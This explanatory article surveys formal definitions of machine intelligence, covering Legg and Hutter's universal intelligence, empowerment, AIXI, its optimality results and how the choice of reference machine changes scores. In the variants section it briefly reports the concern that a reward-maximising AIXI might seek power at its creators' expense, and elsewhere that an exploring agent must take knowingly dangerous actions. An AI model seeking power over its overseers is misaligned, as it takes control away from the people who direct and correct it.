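# Formal definitions of machine intelligence: performance across environments and reachability of future options

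## Agents, environments, rewards and information

Formal definitions of machine intelligence address whether a number can measure how intelligent an arbitrary machine is and, if so, which number. The machine might be a chess program, a chatbot or a robot, and it may share no senses, body or language with the people who want to rate it. IQ scores are little help because they compare one person's results with those of a larger group, and machines form no stable group. Some outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the mix changes as technology advances. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter therefore look for an absolute score, one that does not depend on how other machines perform. Alan Turing's imitation game, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a human in typed conversation, does not provide such a score. Legg and Hutter complain in *Tests of Machine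 Intelligence* (2007) that the game sidesteps the issue and reveals almost nothing about what intelligence is.

Researchers have proposed two kinds of formal definition of machine intelligence. A performance definition scores a machine by the weighted average of the reward it collects across a set of environments. An option definition relates intelligence to the number or diversity of futures a machine can reach.

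The best-known performance definition is Legg and Hutter's. After collecting more than 70 existing definitions, they settled on the informal statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this as a formula, universal intelligence, which averages performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the informal statement as one of the closest things to a consensus in the field. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the formula in *From AGI to ASI*, though not literally, to help ground their terms for human-level and superhuman AI. Legg and Hutter are co-authors of that paper, so it is not an independent endorsement.

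The option family grew out of everyday cases. In the board game Othello, the player with more available moves is usually better off, whatever those moves are later used for. Money and social rank help people and chimpanzees in much the same way. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv drew the advice to "keep your options open" from such cases and defined a quantity, empowerment, that measures how strongly an agent's actions can shape what it later senses. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as how many distinct states an agent can reliably steer the world into. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Wissner-Gross and Freer started from physics and described a force that pushes a system towards states with a greater diversity of possible future paths. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general-purpose goal for adaptive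 behaviour, and Wissner-Gross and Freer wanted a first physical link between intelligence and entropy. Neither group proposed a score for intelligence, so using either quantity as one requires a further argument.

### The loop of actions, observations and rewards

Both families of definitions describe a machine by its inputs and outputs. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends observations back. Legg and Hutter add a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that signals how good the agent's present situation is. This arrangement comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Rewards make it possible to teach a task to a machine without language, just as a trainer teaches a rat by giving it food when it gets the task right.

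Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent and the guess is the action. The observation is the settled coins, the reward is $1 or $0, and the environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out.

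With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time, no heads a quarter of the time, and two heads a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore earns an average of 50 cents a round, and an agent that always guesses 2 earns 25. If each coin instead lands heads four times in five, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so an agent that always guesses 1 earns half of what it would by always guessing 2. An agent that kept a tally of past rounds would notice the bias and switch to 2.

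Formally, the environment and the agent take turns, starting with the environment. Their interaction produces a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂… of observations, rewards and actions. An agent, also called a policy and written π, is a rule that gives a probability for each next action, given the history so far. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives a probability for each next observation and reward, given the history so far. Neither rule has to be deterministic. The definition doesn't restrict how an agent works internally, so a lookup table counts as an agent, and so does a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

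The goal is part of the environment μ, because μ determines when the agent receives rewards. A tester who wants to set a new task therefore has to write a new environment. Legg and Hutter admit that this is a little artificial, since the physical universe doesn't issue rewards. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that reads the state of the world and issues the rewards. They include this system in the environment for simplicity, and they keep it out of the agent because an agent that controlled its own rewards could always give itself the maximum.

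Definitions based on future options don't use a reward. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper also from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv work with only a sensor, an actuator (the part that acts) and the rest of the world. They judge an agent's actions solely by what it perceives afterwards. Turning a page with the left hand is therefore the same act as turning it with the right if the sensor registers only which page is showing, but a different act if the sensor also registers the feel of the moving hand. So researchers who drop the reward still have to decide what the agent senses.

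### Value and horizon

Value is an agent's expected total reward in one environment, V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), where E stands for the average over all the ways the interaction might go. Which of two agents did better can depend on when the scoring stops. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every later cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer draws level at cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 it is ahead by 936 to 900.

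A measure's horizon is how far it extends into the future, in steps or in time. A common way to set the horizon is discounting, which multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γ^i for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps in this example.

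Legg and Hutter reject any fixed horizon for a general definition because every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The Two Coins Game doesn't meet this condition because it can pay a dollar every round forever, but a version in which round k pays 2^(−k) dollars does. In that version, always guessing 1 has a value of 1/2 and always guessing 2 has a value of 1/4 if the coins are fair. A preference for early or late reward remains, but it now comes from each environment's payment schedule rather than from the definition.

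Definitions based on future options leave the choice of horizon open. Klyubin and colleagues measure it in steps, n, while Wissner-Gross and Freer use a length of time, τ. The choice matters in practice because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with five actions has 5^n sequences of n actions, which is 3,125 for five steps and nearly ten million for ten.

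### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Counting reachable futures is simple when every action has one certain result. When results depend on chance, a plain count misleads because it gives likely and barely possible outcomes equal weight. Information theory, which Shannon (1948) developed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* for the sending of messages, provides a remedy. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of work on the measure of that name, introduces the three quantities needed here, each building on the one before.

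Entropy measures the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict than a fair coin's. In the Two Coins Game, the number of heads is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. When N outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N.

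The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits that knowing X provides about Y. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left in Y once X is known. If a player looks at the first of the two fair coins, the uncertainty in the number of heads falls from 1.5 bits to 1 bit, because only the second coin is still unknown. The first coin therefore provides half a bit about the number of heads. Mutual information is symmetric, so the number of heads also provides half a bit about the first coin on average. It determines the first coin if it is 0 or 2, and provides no information about it if it is 1.

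Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can achieve. Suppose an agent lays a coin on a table, choosing heads or tails, and then looks at it. If it always lays heads, its actions and observations share no information, because neither is ever in doubt. If it lays heads nine times in ten, they share 0.47 bits. If it lays heads half the time, they share 1 bit, which is the most any mixture can achieve, so the capacity is 1 bit. Capacity, unlike mutual information, depends only on what the agent's actions could bring about and not on which actions it happens to take. Disturbances lower the capacity. If a draught turns the coin over one time in ten, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits, and if someone tosses the coin again before the agent looks, it falls to zero.

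Capacity also has a direction, unlike mutual information. A barometer reading carries information about tomorrow's rain, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore compute capacity from interventions, setting the input freely and observing the output, rather than from observed correlations. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses.

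The Two Coins Game shows how much the two families of definitions can differ. A guess has no effect on how the coins fall, so the capacity from guess to observation is zero for a player who senses only the coins, even if it doubles its income by guessing well. If the player also sensed the payout, the capacity would be above zero, because a win when two heads are showing reveals that the guess was 2.

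### Kolmogorov complexity

Averaging performance over many environments requires weighting them, and Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Entropy is unsuitable here because it describes a spread of possible outcomes, whereas each environment is a single object.

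A short program can print a string of a trillion 0s by looping a trillion times, and the number one trillion fits into 40 bits, so K is tiny compared with the length of the string. If the string instead records a trillion tosses of a fair coin as 1s and 0s, almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one that stores the whole string. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

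The choice of reference machine can change K only by a limited amount. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that translator to K, whatever the object. A translator of a few thousand bits is negligible next to a trillion-bit string, but for a very simple object it can be longer than the rest of the description.

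### A definition and a test

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string, and a formula built on K is also uncomputable. Some critics argue that a definition nobody can calculate fails as a definition. Legg and Hutter reply that defining something and testing for it are separate tasks, and they cite randomness as an example.

Mathematicians call an infinite sequence Martin-Löf random when it has no significant regularity of any kind, which means that no program can compress it significantly. This definition is exact, but nobody can fully check whether a sequence meets it, because there are infinitely many regularities to look for. In practice, people run a finite set of statistical tests. A sequence that passes them may still have a pattern. For example, the binary digits of π do well on the usual tests, though a short program can print any number of them. If passing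 the tests were the definition of randomness, π would count as random, and so would any sequence built to pass them.

The same trick works on intelligence tests. Legg and Hutter note that a computer with special routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies might earn a respectable IQ but be nearly useless at anything else. That computer would count as intelligent under the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 claim that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the concept as strongly and cleanly as possible and then keep improving the tests.

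The argument is sound but incomplete, because the definition of randomness has support that definitions of intelligence lack. Defining random sequences by the absence of regularity identifies the same sequences as defining them by the impossibility of compression. These starting points are quite different, so their agreement is a good reason to trust the definition. Reward across environments and the reach of future options are also different starting points for defining intelligence, but there is no guarantee that they identify the same machines.

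### A five-by-five grid

Both kinds of definition apply to a world small enough to work out by hand. One example is a grid of 5 by 5 cells with a wall around the outside and none within, a bounded variant of the grids and mazes in Klyubin and colleagues' experiments. Columns run from 1 in the west to 5 in the east and rows from 1 in the south to 5 in the north, so (1,1) is a corner and (3,3) is the centre. The agent occupies one cell and at each step takes one of five actions: move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is. Nothing is random, and the agent's sensor indicates which cell it is in.

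In the south-west corner, moving south, moving west and staying put all have the same result, while in the centre all five actions have different results. The grid has no rewards, so applying a performance definition requires adding them, for example a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches a chosen cell. An option definition needs no rewards, but it requires choosing how many steps ahead to look.

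## Universal intelligence as average performance over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's value in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. Most of the formula follows Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with the value representing the achievement of goals and the sum representing the range of environments. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) has no counterpart in the informal definition, so it needs a separate justification.

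### Goals, time and computability

The formula represents goals as rewards, which work even for agents without language. A designer could instead build a goal into each agent, but then nobody could set that agent a different task. With rewards, however, an agent must first find out what earns them, so a low score may mean that it could not solve the task or that it never discovered what the task was. Researchers who test animals with food face the same difficulty.

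Legg and Hutter considered weighting a reward i steps ahead by 1/i². Under that rule, an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, much as people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead, so nobody has to choose a fixed horizon. Legg and Hutter chose to bound total reward instead because that approach is simpler and more general.

Under this bound, an agent's value depends on its speed only if the environment's rewards do. Suppose an agent starts in a corner of the five-by-five grid and receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the centre. An agent that walks straight there in four steps has a value of 1, and so does an agent that moves at random, because it eventually reaches the centre with probability 1. In another environment in the sum, which gives a reward of 2^(−t) for arriving at step t, the direct walker receives 1/16 and the random one receives less on average.

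An environment is a rule that assigns probabilities. There are uncountably many such rules but only countably many finite descriptions, so most environments cannot be written down or run on a computer. Most would also have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore include only computable environments, whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can still involve chance. A very short program can specify that a fair coin comes up heads half the time, even though no program can predict a run of tosses.

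### Why simple environments count for more

Infinitely many environments remain, and they cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight on the ground that intelligent agents follow Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and gives 58 for k = 5. An IQ test that marks 10 as the right answer is therefore testing whether people follow Occam's razor.

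Following the razor does not guarantee success. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player gets the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. The player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the 13th round. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no then and survive by luck.

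Yes is still the intelligent answer, given what the player knows. A measure of intelligence should therefore give such answers a high score on average, even though they sometimes lead to disaster. Weighting environments by simplicity does this. The same game without the gun has a shorter program, because its 13th round is like all the others. If the shooting takes ten extra bits to specify, the harmless game has 1,024 times the weight of the deadly one, and a player who keeps saying yes scores better overall.

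The argument shows that Occam's razor helps an agent perform well if simple environments have more weight, but not that they should have more weight. Some critics disagree with the formula on this point. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decision-making performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

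The weight halves with each extra bit of program because a bit has two possible values. On the reference machine, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Υ therefore lies between 0 and 1. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), shows that Υ is also the agent's value in a single mixed environment. In effect, a tester picks an environment at random, with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and does not tell the agent which one. Υ is the total reward the agent can then expect.

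A complex environment can be easy. For example, an environment might relate actions to observations in a complicated way but always give the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Its program is very long, yet an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, so by that standard this environment is trivial. They still weight it by its own complexity, because Occam's razor concerns which explanation of the world is likely to be true, not which behaviour works. Legg allows that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution may have some merit, and notes that a similar rule can work well in practice in algorithms that combine the predictions of several "experts".

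### A sum over two environments

Two small environments from Legg and Hutter show how the sum works. The first is a playground slide. At the bottom, an agent can rest, which earns 2^(−k−4) in cycle k, or climb, which earns nothing. From the top, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, earning 2^(−k). An agent that always rests earns 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + …, for a total of 1/16. An agent that climbs whenever it can earns nothing in odd cycles and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … in even ones, for a total of 1/3.

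The second environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k if the agent's action differs from its previous one, and 0 otherwise. There is no previous action in cycle 1, so an agent that changes its action every cycle receives a total of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. An agent that never changes its action receives 0.

These totals follow Legg's thesis, in which the agent acts first. In the 2007 paper the environment acts first, so every reward arrives one cycle later. This halves all the totals but doesn't change how the agents compare.

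Both environments offer two actions, A and B. On the slide, A means rest and B means climb. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program is 4 bits long for the slide and 3 bits long for the alternating environment, so their weights are 1/16 and 1/8. Real programs would be much longer.

| Agent | Value on the slide | Value in the alternating environment | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
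| Always A | 0.063 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Always B | 0.333 | 0 | 0.021 |
| A or B at random | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| B, A, B, A, … | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The last agent gets the highest possible reward in both environments, because action A does no harm at the top of the slide. Yet it learns nothing and ignores its rewards. Two environments are too few to distinguish intelligence from a habit that happens to work. The full sum also includes environments that reward repeating an action, or changing it every third cycle, and the same agent would do badly in them.

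### Which agents score higher

Legg and Hutter check that Υ ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, at least among agents that are not trying to fail. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It excels at chess, but the rules take a fairly long program to describe, so chess has little weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments.

A table learner does better than either. It records the rewards that followed each observation-action pair. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It cannot discover the alternating pattern because its table leaves out its previous action, but a learner that keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards can. Neither learner looks beyond the next reward, so both tend to rest on the slide. A two-step planner adds up the next two rewards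 it expects. In the first two cycles, resting twice earns about 0.05 while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25, so the planner climbs. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, ranks highest.

Only AIXI's place in the ranking follows mathematically from the definition of Υ. For the others, Legg and Hutter argue that the more capable agent has a higher value "in general" or in almost all environments, but they don't add up the weighted differences. This falls short of a proof because the more capable agent can do worse in some environments. On the slide, if the table learner settles on resting from the start, it rests 95% of the time, including half of its random moves, and earns about 0.08 in total, while the random agent earns 0.225. The table learner's higher rank therefore depends on gains in other environments outweighing losses like this one. That is very plausible, but nobody has calculated it.

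The step to a longer memory has a similar gap. A bigger table takes more experience to fill, and in the alternating environment three quarters of the available reward arrives by cycle 3, before either learner has useful statistics. Their scores would differ clearly if the same reward were spread evenly over a thousand cycles. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher Υ. They do not try to rank humans, whose brains specialise in processing information from human senses and who might not score especially well compared with some learning algorithms.

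Deep Blue's rank is the most surprising. Legg concludes that it scores lower than an agent that can only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111…, because those sequences have very short programs and chess does not. He admits that this is counterintuitive. The comparison also depends on an assumption about how Deep Blue responds to input that is not a chess position, since its Υ is otherwise undefined. Legg also concludes that AI research of the time had gone backwards on this measure by concentrating on increasingly specialised systems.

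### AIXI and its guarantees

At each step, AIXI treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about which environment it is in. It weights each hypothesis by 2^(−K(μ)) multiplied by the probability that μ assigned to everything observed so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over all possible continuations, assuming that it will also choose optimally at every later step.

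The Two Coins Game shows the first part of this on a small scale. Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses. The first is that both coins are fair, and the second is that each lands heads four times in five. The second takes four more bits to describe, so it starts with one sixteenth of the weight of the first. Two heads have a probability of 0.25 under the first and 0.64 under the second, so each round with two heads multiplies the second's relative weight by 2.56. After two such rounds, the agent still guesses 1. After three, the hypotheses are about equally likely, and the agent switches to guessing 2 because it expects two heads with a probability of 0.45 and one head with a probability of 0.41. AIXI does the same with infinitely many hypotheses, which is one reason no computer can run it. Planning does not help here because guesses do not affect the coins, but it is why AIXI climbs in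 the slide example.

AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from a ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's existing equations. Legg gives the top score to a modified AIXI without discounting, because Hutter's original discounts future rewards and Υ does not.

Removing the discount also means that a best agent may not exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment that gives a reward only once, the first time the agent takes a certain action. The reward is 1 − 1/t if that happens at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but waiting forever yields nothing, so no agent is the best one. This environment satisfies Legg and Hutter's bound, since its total reward stays below 1. The usual proof that a best agent exists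 requires that events in the far future make little difference to the total reward. Without discounting they can make a large difference, so although Υ has an upper limit, this proof does not show that any agent reaches it.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every agent, even one that does nothing, has this property when the environments include all computable ones. If agent B beats agent A in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes A's action and 0 forever to any other. B does worse than A in that environment, so it cannot be at least as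 good everywhere.

An agent is self-optimising in an environment if its performance eventually approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter proved a more informative guarantee, that if any agent is self-optimising throughout a class of environments, then so is a version of AIXI that considers only that class. Legg shows that many standard problems belong to classes for which such an agent exists, including the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds.

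The guarantee does not limit how long learning takes. If one of a thousand buttons gives a reward and the rest give nothing, the right button can be described in about 10 bits, but any agent, including AIXI, needs about 500 presses on average to find it. The guarantee also does not cover all computable environments together. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent has to choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward forever and the other to none. An agent that chooses correctly here would choose wrongly if the doors were swapped, so no agent can be self-optimising in both environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that the theorem does not apply to AIXI in its general form, and that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the reference machine.

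The underlying problem is that AIXI doesn't explore enough. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it avoids. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in any computable environment, but later work showed that with some starting weights it does not. Adding exploration helps, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an exploring agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap, because every action there is as good as any other.

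An agent that eventually behaves like AIXI does not necessarily have the highest Υ, because Υ counts reward from the first step and the agent cannot recover reward it loses while learning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, a more practical variant whose behaviour converges to AIXI's if its hypotheses include the true environment and its range of policies is broad enough. The paper infers that Self-AIXI therefore has the maximum score, but this does not follow from convergence alone.

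### Objections to the formula

One objection is that no real environment limits its total reward to 1. Legg and Hutter agree that it would be odd to demand this of the universe. They reply that the limit applies to the system that issues the rewards, which they made part of the environment only for simplicity. A designer can build that system to respect the limit, for example by discounting. This reply is convincing for a test, where somebody designs the rewards anyway, but less helpful for rating an animal or a person in ordinary life, because a tester would first have to decide what counts as reward.

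A second objection is that the universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known physical law is incomputable in the relevant sense. An environment counts as computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of future events. Quantum computers can solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer with enough time could compute anything they can. If physicists found an incomputable process, it might be possible to rebuild the definition on a more powerful model of computation. Even without that change, computable approximations of the universe would remain very accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that did well in computable environments would probably still do well.

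A more fundamental objection is that Υ ignores computing resources, so an agent loses no marks for needing a planet-sized computer for each move. Several researchers include limited resources in their definitions of intelligence. The AI researcher Pei Wang, quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, defines it as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter consider such additions superfluous if limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, since every agent then faces them anyway. If the limits could disappear, they consider the additions wrong, because it would be strange to deny intelligence to the immensely capable machines that would result. They add that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

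The rat example is a good argument against rewarding economy for its own sake. The claim that limits are unnecessary is weaker, because the environment in the formal model waits for each action however long it takes. An agent that needed a century per move would lose nothing in Υ, although it would be useless for driving a car. The formula does reward one kind of economy, learning from little data, because an agent that learns quickly misses less reward.

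Because the measure ignores resources, it also counts a gigantic look-up table as intelligent if the table performs well, a problem the philosopher Ned Block raised for the Turing test. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and say that what matters is how well something works. Leike and Hutter later proved that, when rewards are discounted, a table that stores AIXI's choices for the first k steps and does anything at all afterwards can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score if k is large enough. More computing can still raise an agent's score by improving its choices. Genewein and colleagues expect Υ to rise gradually, at least in principle, as suitable algorithms receive more computing power and data.

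### Variants of the formula

Researchers who want to account for resources can divide performance by the resources used. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who describes intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, has proposed a score of this kind, which adjusts performance on each goal for the computing effort it takes. But a simple ratio can rank a weak agent above a much stronger one. An agent that earns 0.5 with 100 units of computing gets 0.005, while an agent that earns 0.01 with a single unit gets 0.01. Legg and Hutter prefer to treat intelligence per unit of computing as a separate quantity and an important goal for AI research. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach to energy. It starts from Υ, replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and rates an algorithm together with the hardware it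 runs on.

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allow rewards between −1 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, so that environments can punish. Every environment then has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. Every agent also has a mirror image, which treats punishments as the original treats rewards. The mirror-image agent's value in the mirrored environment is the negative of the original agent's value in the original environment.

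If each environment has the same weight as its mirror image, an agent and its mirror image have opposite scores, and any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0. Alexander and Hutter show how to alter a reference machine to ensure these equal weights. Every program must begin with one of two keywords, and the second makes the machine reverse the rewards, so the programs for an environment and its mirror image have the same length.

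This fixes the weakness in the small sum above, where the agent that blindly alternates earned 0.083, the highest total of the four. With the mirror images included, all four agents lose as much as they gain. An agent that responds to its rewards can do better by alternating where alternation is rewarded and repeating itself where alternation is punished, earning 1/2 in one environment and losing little in the other. A score above 0 therefore requires responding to rewards under the symmetrical version, but not under the original formula.

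Agents that consistently collect punishments get negative scores, but whether they are unintelligent is debatable. Someone who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test must know as much as someone who gets every answer right. Alexander and Hutter suggest that the absolute value of the score is an equally valid measure, of how consistently an agent can push its total reward to either extreme. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) adds that if a weighted score gives 0 to every agent whose behaviour stays the same when rewards and punishments are swapped, it must also give every agent and its mirror image opposite scores.

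Wyeth and Hutter make a more radical change by replacing rewards altogether with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. Part of their motive is safety. An AIXI that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose, so Wyeth and Hutter want agents whose goals a user can specify directly. They prove that a best agent exists for any continuous utility function, a condition that the example with the reward of 1 − 1/t violates. But a measure of intelligence based on a single utility function would lose the variety of goals in Υ, which comes from each environment having its own rewards. The score would show how well an agent pursues one goal in many environments, and a tester who wanted breadth would have to average over utility functions as well.

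AIXI's hypotheses include programs that may stop producing output, and no algorithm can weed them all out, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. Using utility functions makes explicit a choice about how to interpret the missing probability, which the original formula leaves implicit. It can be read as a chance of death, after which no more reward arrives. Wyeth and Hutter formalize this reading, building on a suggestion in the 2024 textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. They also propose reading it as ignorance about what happens next, and they explore a cautious rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

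Agents can rank differently depending on whether the missing probability is read as death or as ignorance. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction first. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If the ending is read as death, always taking action 2 has a value of only 2/3. If it is read as ignorance, the value is 4/3, because the smallest reward in this environment is 1 and so even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they note that reading it as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

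## How the choice of environments and weights changes the score

Universal intelligence gives each environment a weight of 2^(−K), and K depends on the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, switching between two given machines changes K by at most a constant c, the length of the program that translates between them. The switch therefore changes an environment's weight by at most a factor of 2^c. Legg and Hutter expect c to be small for reasonable machines.

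The theorem limits how much each weight can change, but a ranking depends on the weights relative to one another. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Agent a has a value of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and agent b has the reverse. If the shortest program is 3 bits long for A and 8 bits long for B, the weights are 1/8 and 1/256, so agent a scores about 0.113 and agent b about 0.016. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, the agents' scores swap too, which reverses the ranking. Each length has changed by only 5 bits, and a translator between two real programming languages would be much longer than that.

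Legg and Hutter concede that a change of machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple. A third agent, c, shows why this is plausible. With a value of 0.8 in both environments, c outscores a and b as long as the two program lengths differ by two bits or less. At three bits, one of the specialists overtakes it. An agent that does well in both environments therefore keeps its lead under moderate changes in the weights, but the definition doesn't limit how large those changes can be.

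### Machines that favour one environment

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows that, for any environment, there is a universal machine that gives it a weight of 1/2 and leaves almost none for all the others combined. The construction modifies an ordinary machine so that the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment. The new machine can still run every program the old one could, but each must now begin with a fixed number of extra zeros, for example eleven. Any other program with fewer zeros before the first 1 never finishes. With eleven zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048. If the chosen environment is chess, with a reward of 1 for winning, a Deep Blue that always won would score at least 1/2, and no agent could score noticeably more.

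Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a similar example. On a natural machine, the probability that a random program prints the record of a million coin tosses is about 2^(−1,000,000). If the machine is changed so that the program "0" prints this string and "1" followed by any original program runs that program as before, the probability rises above 1/2. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about a million bits.

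Every agent is provably Pareto optimal, so if one agent beats another in some environment, the other wins in a different one. A tester can therefore use Hibbard's construction to put either agent first, by choosing a universal Turing machine that concentrates the weight on an environment where that agent wins.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant because they prove only theorems that hold for every choice. But *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that, for any given sequence, two machines can assign probabilities that differ by any ratio, and many people regard the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory.

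A predictor of this kind can recover from badly chosen initial weights as it sees more data. If a program can generate the sequence of bits, the predictor's number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a change of machine adds only a limited number. For example, a predictor that uses Müller's altered machine starts by predicting one particular million-bit string, but stops as soon as a bit fails to match. An agent such as AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may never try the actions that its initial weights make it avoid.

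### How far a chosen machine can move a score

Leike and Hutter proved a set of theorems about this weakness. They treat the choice of machine as a choice of weights. The weights must be positive for every environment and add up to at most 1, and a program must be able to approximate them from below. Scaling down a permitted set of weights and adding the freed weight to a single environment gives another permitted set. Rewards are discounted and values lie between 0 and 1. In the table, ε is any positive number, however small.

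| What stays fixed | What an adversary picks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with some machine | The machine for scoring | AIXI scores at most ε, and the best agent at least 1 − ε |
| The machine for scoring | AIXI's own machine | AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score |
| Any computable agent | The machine for scoring | The agent scores within ε of the highest possible score |
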